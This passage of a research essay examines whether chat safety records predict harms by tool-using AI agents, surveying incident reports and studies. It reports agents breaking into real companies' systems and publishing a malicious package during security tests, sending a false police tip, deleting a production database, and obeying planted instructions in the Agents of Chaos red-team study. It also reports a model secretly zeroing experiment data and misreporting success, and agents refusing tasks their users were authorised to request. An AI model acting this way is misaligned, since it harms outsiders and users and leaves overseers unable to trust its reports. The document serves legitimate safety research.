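Transluce's published rate of severe cases also does not measure how often agents cause serious damage, because Transluce counts a case as severe if it had serious consequences or if the agent's behaviour was flagrant. In one example, an agent invented a dozen product decisions, recorded them as the user's own and saved them to the project. The user objected, the file was withdrawn and little damage resulted, but the case counts as severe because the agent had made everything up. This definition is sensible for studying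 how models behave.

Anthropic scored tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. Anthropic intends the scores only for comparing actions. Nothing suggests that an error with medical records does 2.6 times as much harm as an error with a meeting reminder, so the scores can't serve as the losses in the formula above.

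Rare, very large losses are the hardest to include because they can dominate the total without appearing in the data. A record of 18,000 sessions with no such loss is still consistent with a rate of one in 6,000. If the loss would be $1 million, that rate implies an expected loss of up to $167 per session, which may be more than the session was worth. The true figure could easily be a thousand times smaller, but the record alone doesn't show that.

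### Published rates for agents

Several organisations have published figures that look like harm rates for agents, and almost every one uses a different denominator.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Actions users would strongly object to | Replayed internal coding tasks | 63 per 100,000 |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe monitor evasion | SWE-chat sessions | 1.9% |
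| Tang and colleagues | Failures that users visibly objected to | Sessions | 78 per 100 |
| Anthropic | Actions that appear irreversible, harmful or not | Tool calls | 0.8% |
| Lia and Roy Dipta | Planted instructions followed | Test runs in which the agent read them | 20.4% |

The second and third rows both use SWE-chat data, but their figures differ by a factor of about 40. Most of that gap must come from what the researchers counted. Tang and colleagues included any failure that a user pushed back against, such as ignoring a request to keep a change small, and one session could contain several. They missed failures that users never noticed or fixed without comment. The count also depends on the method. Their first automated pass found 29,896 failures, and a second pass, which checked whether the conversation supported each claim, kept only 16,118.

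None of these figures has a counterpart for chat with the same kind of harm and the same denominator.

Public incident databases count incidents but don't measure how much AI was used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But ChatGPT's weekly users alone grew from about 300 million to 850 million during 2025. Reporting habits may also have changed, so the counts don't show whether a typical use of AI became more or less dangerous.

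*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm to someone. The share was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues do not treat these shares as a measure of the danger of autonomy, because the catalogue does not record how many systems were in use and because the most common kind of report differs by level of autonomy. Security researchers' demonstrations rarely harm anyone, while reports of accidents nearly always involve harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources of reports raised the overall share from 24% to 40%.

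Estimating exposure separately can reverse the impression that raw counts give. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to estimate how often people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They calculated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Matching reports in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI's percentages apply to other companies' chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they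 found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

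## Harms that cannot happen in a conversation

A model in a text-only chat cannot cause harms that require it to take an action, so the absence of those harms from its chat record is not evidence that it would avoid them as an agent. The record may still contain evidence of habits, such as ignoring warnings or doing more than the user asked, that could cause harm once the model has tools.

### The permissions behind each kind of harm

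Each kind of harm depends on a permission that someone has to give the agent, on purpose or by accident:

| Harm | Permission that makes it possible | Nearest equivalent in text-only chat |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | Changing or deleting files, databases or servers | Suggesting a destructive command |
| Using credentials nobody granted | Reading places that hold passwords or access tokens, and connecting to the services they open | Repeating a password the user pasted in |
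| Moving money | Using a payment account, card or wallet | Giving bad financial advice |
| Contacting outsiders | Sending email, posting, or submitting forms | Drafting a message for the user to send |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Reading material that strangers can edit, plus any permission above | Giving a distorted summary of a pasted document |
| Harm between agents | Exchanging messages or files with other agents | None |

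Almost every coding agent can destroy data, because its job requires changing files. Developers often leave passwords and tokens in settings files and logs, so a user who lets an agent read a folder may give it access to these credentials without realising it. An agent may also search for credentials itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its earlier models, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

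Agents can also contact people who never chose to deal with them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. A chat assistant could write the same attack, but a person would have to ask for it and then post it.

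The damage from hidden instructions depends on what else the agent can do, which makes this class harder to assess separately.

Two permissions can also create a risk that neither creates alone. An agent can leak private email only if it can both read the email and send messages, so a developer who assessed each tool separately would miss the risk.

### Claude models in real systems during security tests

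In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents in 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a seventh run, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

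All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, and was given no limits on where it could look, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

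In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model found the real company online and attacked it. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data and deleted records.

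An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without prompting when it identified the target as real. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 went the furthest. It decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. It needed an email address to register an account, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but failed, and eventually found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats. One scanner leaked its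 credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic changed its explanation over the next six weeks. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its own prompts had misled the models. By the end of August it was also blaming the models' behaviour, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September assessment identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task.

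The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic restarted the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route.

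A chat record could not have contained these break-ins, because a model without tools can't connect to anything. It could have shown the model's habit of explaining away evidence, but a short conversation would probably have given a reassuring result. Mythos 5 did well on a test much like a chat, in which it was shown a single output and asked whether the output looked real.

As the run went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, around its 70th action, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, long after most conversations would have ended.

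A smaller experiment found an effect that chat tests might detect. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns followed it. Three turns is short even for a chat, but the user normally writes after every reply, so a developer would have to deliberately design a test in which the model takes three turns in a row.

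Chat records did not predict the incidents, and Anthropic's pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe either. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted targets.

The incidents are also a poor guide to how often Claude does this. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. The rate among runs with a working connection could be much higher. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because ordinary users don't ask Claude to hack anything and the released models have safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents.

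However, fixing the misleading prompts may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that had deliberately given it access. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario in a simulation, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

### A false tip to the police

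On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

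Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four types of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude gets around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation seems to fit the police tip poorly. The task was to make up something to do on the page, and filling out the form was an obvious choice, but the model wrongly treated a live police form as practice material.

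If a novelist asks a chat assistant what a tip to the police might say, an invented tip is a good answer. It becomes harmful when an agent sends it to people who might act on it. A chat record could contain thousands of such answers, and even a very thorough review would find nothing to correct.

The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Similarly, the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached after the July security incidents hadn't noticed the break-ins.

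In chat, the person harmed is often the user, who can complain or flag the reply. An agent can harm outsiders who don't know an AI was involved and have no button for reporting the harm. A developer who relied on user reports would therefore undercount harms from agents more than harms from chat.

### A production database lost in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had destroyed his company's production database, the live database its service depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that three months of customer data had vanished in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the agent apologised afterwards. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), apparently about the same case, said that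 the loss turned out to be temporary.

Crane blamed Cursor and Claude, among others, while many commentators online blamed Crane. Wicho pointed to both questionable cloud infrastructure and the agent's attempt to reconcile some data. All of these could have contributed. The same model making the same mistake would have done less damage on a copy of the database. A chat record covers only the model, not the tool or the permissions.

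The deletion could not have happened in chat, but chat records seem most likely to reveal the underlying habit in this case. Programmers regularly ask chat assistants for database commands, and some of the suggested commands would presumably destroy data if someone ran them unchecked. A developer could review old replies and estimate how many contain such commands. That estimate would be more useful for predicting what agents will do than a count of policy violations, because it treats each reply as a proposed action.

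A chat-based safety test would miss errors that depend on the agent's surroundings. A command to empty a database may be right for a test system and disastrous on the live one. In chat, the user usually knows which system they are connected to and can decide where to run the command, but an agent has to find out which system it is on.

Shumer intervened quickly enough to save some of his files, but few people would have been able to save this database in nine seconds.

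### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues built six agents with OpenClaw and let 20 AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine. It could use email, message people and sometimes other agents on Discord, run commands on its machine, and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge, and many of the attacks came from other people.

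The study describes eleven cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five other attempts that the agents resisted. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret, then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more prompting, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its entire local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

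The agents also gave away private information. Ash sent a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner but who claimed to be short of time. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but it disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the whole email, so a tester who asked only for the number would have missed the leak.

The most elaborate attack used hidden instructions. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the rules, later added harmful ones. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked, so one compromised agent could have affected several.

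Some of the harms between agents were less serious than they sound. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. That is not much more than an agent uses in one average request in the OpenRouter data that Borri and colleagues analysed. A bigger problem may be that agents started background programs with no end condition, reported success and left those programs running on their owners' machines.

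Several of the failed attacks resembled familiar ways to bypass a chat assistant's safety training. One agent refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and it rejected fake system settings and false administrator tags combined with role-play. Many of the successful attacks exploited features that a simple chat assistant lacks, such as a persistent memory or an owner whom someone can impersonate. For example, an attacker on Discord took the name of the owner of the agent Ash. In an existing channel, Ash checked the account number and refused to cooperate, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request.

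We would expect this pattern if safety training on conversations mainly protects against attacks that happen in conversations. But Shapira and colleagues didn't record every failed attempt, and they didn't try the same attacks on chat assistants, so the evidence for that explanation is weak.

The agent Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. He rejected each remedy Ash offered, and Ash made larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. Users would probably give good ratings to a chat assistant that apologises and tries harder when they are upset. Here, the same behaviour let a stranger put the agent out of service until its owner stepped in.

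The study was not designed to measure how often any of this happens. The researchers were trying to cause failures, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the early-stage software often malfunctioned. The study's cases are best used as a list of situations to test.

### Harms that occur in both settings

Both chat assistants and agents can deceive users about completed work. A chat assistant can say that it has checked a calculation when it hasn't, and the agent Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. Because the false statement is text in both cases, chat records provide some direct evidence about this kind of harm.

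Agents can do more than chat assistants to hide the truth. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents that had objected to a planned experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment relied on with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only when a simulated colleague asked specific questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, and the other ten models in none of their 200 combined runs.

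Those figures shouldn't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by trying it on a few of them, including Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. But the case illustrates why an agent's deception is harder to catch than a chatbot's. A person reading a chat can often check a claim against the answer in front of them, while the simulated team would have had to inspect the files.

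Agents can also produce prohibited content, since a model that will write a threat in chat can write one in an email. Harmful tasks often mix text with actions. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional startup founder who was closing his company. The model emailed 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved. When one investor questioned the figure, it drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and it later removed the transfer from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

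GPT-5.5 could have drafted the misleading reply in an ordinary chat, so chat evidence about whether it helps with fraud is relevant here. But it needed tools to send the notices and alter the spreadsheet, and *Mind the GAP* found that models sometimes refuse a request in words but make the tool calls anyway.

### Harms that belong mainly to conversation

Other harms come from the conversation itself. A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or get bad advice about self-harm from it, even if the model has no tools. An agent that spends an hour repairing software has almost no chance to cause this kind of harm. Anthropic already does much of the testing separately. Its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers prohibited requests, child safety and bias in one part and agentic safety in another.

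Moving work from chat to agents therefore removes some exposure, but probably not much, because the tasks that move first, such as programming, carried little of this risk in chat either. Suppose one chat in 1,000 is about self-harm, and 40% of all chats, all about programming, move to agents. The number of self-harm conversations stays the same, and their share of the remaining chats rises to one in 600. If each programming chat turned into several agent sessions, the share across both products would fall, and a developer who looked only at that share might wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

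Personal agents may not reduce this exposure. An OpenClaw agent has a name, a personality its owner helped choose, and a memory that lasts between conversations, so it could encourage emotional attachment at least as much as an ordinary chatbot does.

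## Whether safe behaviour learned in chat holds when the model has tools

Researchers can test directly whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it as an agent. In a paired experiment, they give the model the same request twice, once as ordinary chat and once with tools that could carry it out, and compare the results. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the tools, the instructions around the request, or changes in its wording.

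In these experiments, models nearly always refused less often when they had tools. The drop ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 80, and it tends to be larger when the harm comes from the model's actions rather than its text.

### Browser agents in 2024

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task also had a chat version. For example, a user might ask a chat model to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser agent had to write the email and send it to a particular address. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites to avoid real harm.

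GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, attempted 12% of the harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent when asked directly. When people reworded the requests to get past the refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. The 12% and 74% are the fairer comparison of chat with agents, because the results with reworded requests measure resistance to attack.

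A browser agent reads a lot of text from web pages, and a long prompt might weaken refusals by itself. Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested this by putting about 25,000 tokens of web page content in front of the chat requests. GPT-4o still complied with fewer than 10% of the harmful requests, so prompt length didn't explain the difference between its behaviour in chat and as a browser agent.

AgentHarm, another test set from the same period, gives models harmful tasks along with the tools to carry them out. *Mind the GAP* reports that the AgentHarm paper found models surprisingly willing to comply, and that some refused only after running several tools. AgentHarm scored refusals and completed harm separately, so the scores don't show how often a model did both in the same run. For example, a model that refused in 40% of runs and did harm in 60% might never have done both in one run, or might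 have done harm in every run where it refused.

### Refusing in words while making the call

*Mind the GAP* counted these overlaps. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Most scenarios used known methods for getting around refusals. Every model had tools in every run, so the study compares a model's text with its tool calls and doesn't compare chat with agent use. A program checked each tool call against fixed rules.

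When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised, they still refused in the reply but attempted a forbidden call 219 times, in roughly 5% of runs.

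Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem, because the study scored the reply that came after all the tool calls. A model could look up patient records, realise what they were and then decline to share them. Other cases are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real social security numbers or passwords into its tool calls. In another run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to comply, but then tried to read four secret credentials anyway. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if necessary, and in that run they did.

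With no special encouragement or warning, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Most of its advantage came from making no calls, which it did in 74% of runs. When the models did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are similar partly because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that read data counted as forbidden, so making no calls was often the only correct response.

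Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared chat with tool use in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get around it. They measured whether the model's text recommended breaking the rules (speech), whether the model tried a transfer that the bank then blocked (attempts), and whether a prohibited transfer went through in a version of the bank that allowed it (effects).

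In one example, a model refused in chat to move $2,000 because the sum was over the limit. Given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it sent two payments of $1,000. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in text, but with tools it broke them in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, broke no rules on plain requests with tools, but broke them in 76% of the requests described as internal adjustments. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show Mistral recommending violations in up to 18% of cases.

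The chat versions of these models had no way to move money, so they would have made no prohibited transfers however they were inclined to behave. Only the results on what the models said are evidence of their behaviour in chat.

On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people who count only completed harm will miss many attempts. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the two rates come from separate runs and the second version of the bank was supposed to let violations through. But *Mind the GAP* supports the general point, finding that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of private data in all six models without detectably reducing how often they attempted such calls. A developer who blocks these calls could therefore see no harmful outcomes even though the model keeps attempting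 them.

### Matched requests with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests and gave them to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their main measure looks only at requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{all requests refused in chat}}$$

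A model therefore can't get a bad score just because it rarely refuses. The last column below, calculated from their other figures, gives the rate for requests that the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
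| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's overall refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its safety with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Both models were less likely to make an unsafe call for a request they had refused in chat than for one they hadn't, Llama by about half and Qwen only slightly.

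Command-R looks safest partly because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording between versions as well, since their tool prompts asked the model to use particular tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, left the request itself alone and changed only the instructions and tools around it. They ran AgentHarm tasks on eight open-weight models, and refusals fell in all of them, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Four of the models show the range:

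| Model | Chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model to behave like an agent made little difference, but showing it the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, even when it was instructed to answer in prose. From the chat column alone, these four models would have seemed about equally safe.

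Part of the fall could come from a change in how behaviour was measured. A language model judged refusals in chat, while a program checked for harmful tool calls once the models could see the tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons first might behave more carefully.

### Why refusals weaken

The most obvious explanation for the gap between behaviour in chat and behaviour with tools is that developers teach models to refuse mainly with short conversations. Gupta and colleagues say safety training and testing still focus overwhelmingly on text, which would fit their results. But Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell whether the gap comes from the initial training on text, safety training, training in tool use, or some combination.

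They did find evidence against another explanation, that models with tools fail to recognise harmful requests. They recorded each model's internal activity in chat and found a pattern that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When the models had tools and a harmful request was compared with a harmless one, a score based on this pattern was still higher for the harmful request 76% to 91% of the time. At the same score, however, the models refused much less often with tools, especially when the score was low. With tools, a request apparently has to look more harmful before the model refuses it. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, stronger signs that a system was real changed the model's reasoning but not its actions.

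Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues applied an automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient to requests that the models had refused both in chat and with tools. Within 40 steps, the attack broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in chat.

Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when the models had tools, in four of the five they tested. Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe tool calls but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. Where this worked, the model usually made no call at all. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

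Long contexts probably contribute too. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to pick the pocket of a person in a photo. The models could use tools to zoom in, read text in the image, label objects or run code before answering. They failed to refuse more often as they used more tools, and Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request gets buried under the tool results.

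The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because refusing may have caused the low number of tool calls. A model that spots the harm immediately has no reason to use a tool. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The contents of the tool results mattered little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the same image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one. A long context can't be the whole explanation, because refusals in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment fell before the models had run any tools.

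System prompts have a large effect once a model can act. In *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with instructions to check authorisation, 31% with a neutral prompt, and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude's range was narrower, from 95% to 74%. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety instructions cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Companies that build agents on someone else's model write their own system prompts, so the developer's safety results from chat may come from tests with quite different instructions.

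### When the danger depends on the situation

In most of these experiments the request was obviously harmful, so a model could act safely by refusing. Agents often get requests whose harm depends on facts they have yet to discover, such as whether a database is a test copy or the live one.

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks in a sealed environment with a real browser, file system and command line. Some users had good intentions and others bad, and simulated colleagues sometimes tried to mislead the agent. Among tasks where the agent got far enough to face the danger, a language-model judge rated Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour unsafe in 49% and OpenAI's o3-mini's in 73%. A large share of the unsafe behaviour came from harmless-looking requests that had an easy but unsafe solution.

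The agents failed before reaching the dangerous point in 35% to 49% of tasks, often because they couldn't log in or find their way around a website. Across all tasks, the unsafe rates were roughly 30% for Sonnet 4 and 41% for o3-mini. A more capable agent would reach that point more often, so its overall unsafe rate could rise even if its judgement stayed the same.

A program that checked only the final state of the environment measured an unsafe rate of 32% for o3-mini, compared with the judge's 73%. Unlike the judge, the program could not detect unfinished attempts or harmful messages. However, the judge sometimes missed leaked documents that the program caught.

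An agent can also fail by refusing work that its user is entitled to have done. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, separated how dangerous a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. To take an invented example, a user might ask an agent to wipe a server that its owner has approved for wiping, or to make an ordinary change to a file that the company's rules say nobody may touch. The agent can find out which case it is in by reading its surroundings. Yang and colleagues built families of tasks that share the same tools and steps but differ in these two respects, and tested 17 set-ups:

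| Model | Unauthorised actions blocked (routine-looking) | Authorised tasks completed (risky-looking) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.5 would score nearly perfectly on a test that counted only blocked actions, yet it failed on more than two thirds of the risky-looking tasks it had permission to do. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, though Yang and colleagues designed the matched tasks to need similar skills. The completion rate also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks in OpenClaw and 28.1% in OpenAI's Codex, while blocking about as many of the unauthorised ones in both.

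### The argument that refusal is the wrong tool

Li and Zhao's distinction between harmful text and actions that exceed the user's authority leads them to argue that refusal is the wrong safeguard for agents. Withholding a harmful text prevents the harm, but an agent usually needs to do the task without overstepping. They write the authority that an action $a$ uses as $\text{auth}(a)$ and the authority the user granted as $A$, and count the action as safe in this respect only if

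$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A$$

that is, if everything the action requires falls within what the user allowed. They treat prompt injection as a separate source of harm.

A score based on refusals doesn't measure how much authority an agent uses. Suppose two agents complete the same task, one with a tool that can reach a single folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. Neither refuses, so they get the same score, although the second agent took much more power than it needed. Li and Zhao would separately score whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it resisted instructions from outsiders.

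The evidence here comes from three recent studies. In the simplest setting, models trained to detect prompt injection seemed to learn the surface features of attacks rather than the intent behind them, and a single suspicious word could raise false refusals by up to 50%. When such models worked as agents over several steps, they failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the same model without the training. Leading models with no special training against injection used only the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. One reason may be that narrow tools often require more details, such as which folder to use, which makes broad tools easier to call.

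Li and Zhao claim that safety training can make an agent less safe. In their example, material the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to demonstrate an account-deletion feature on user 7731. The original model refused, while a version trained to resist prompt injection obeyed 78% of such attacks. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with the broader safety training that large developers use.

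The other, much stronger claim is that training on inputs and desired outputs cannot teach a model to stay within its authority, because the inputs don't contain information about that authority. The AGENTBOUNDARY results count against this. If models responded only to how a task looks, they would carry out routine-looking actions whether or not they had permission, but 14 of the 17 set-ups blocked more than 80% of the unauthorised ones. General caution explains some of this, since most set-ups also failed on more than half of the risky-looking authorised tasks. But Kimi K3 blocked as many unauthorised actions as GPT-5.5 while completing twice as many authorised ones, so models can differ in how well they distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions.

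Yang and colleagues also trained a small additional model that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, based on what the agent has found so far. Across ten set-ups, it raised the rate of completing authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the rate of blocking unauthorised actions by 5.4 points. The improvement came from training this additional model, while the main model stayed the same.

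An agent that doesn't know whether it is authorised to act can also ask. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained with rewards for good behaviour on tasks that involve tools. In one example, a user who claims to be the system administrator asks the agent to remove some temporary files. The agent notes that deletion is irreversible and asks for approval first. The trained agents remained reasonably good at ordinary tool use, whereas Li and Zhao describe a collapse.

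So the claim that nobody can train action safety into a model looks wrong, or at least too broad. Li and Zhao's practical advice, to give an agent only the permissions it needs and enforce them outside the model, doesn't depend on that claim. Even a well-trained agent makes mistakes, and limiting its permissions caps the damage they can do.

### Reasons to expect some carry-over

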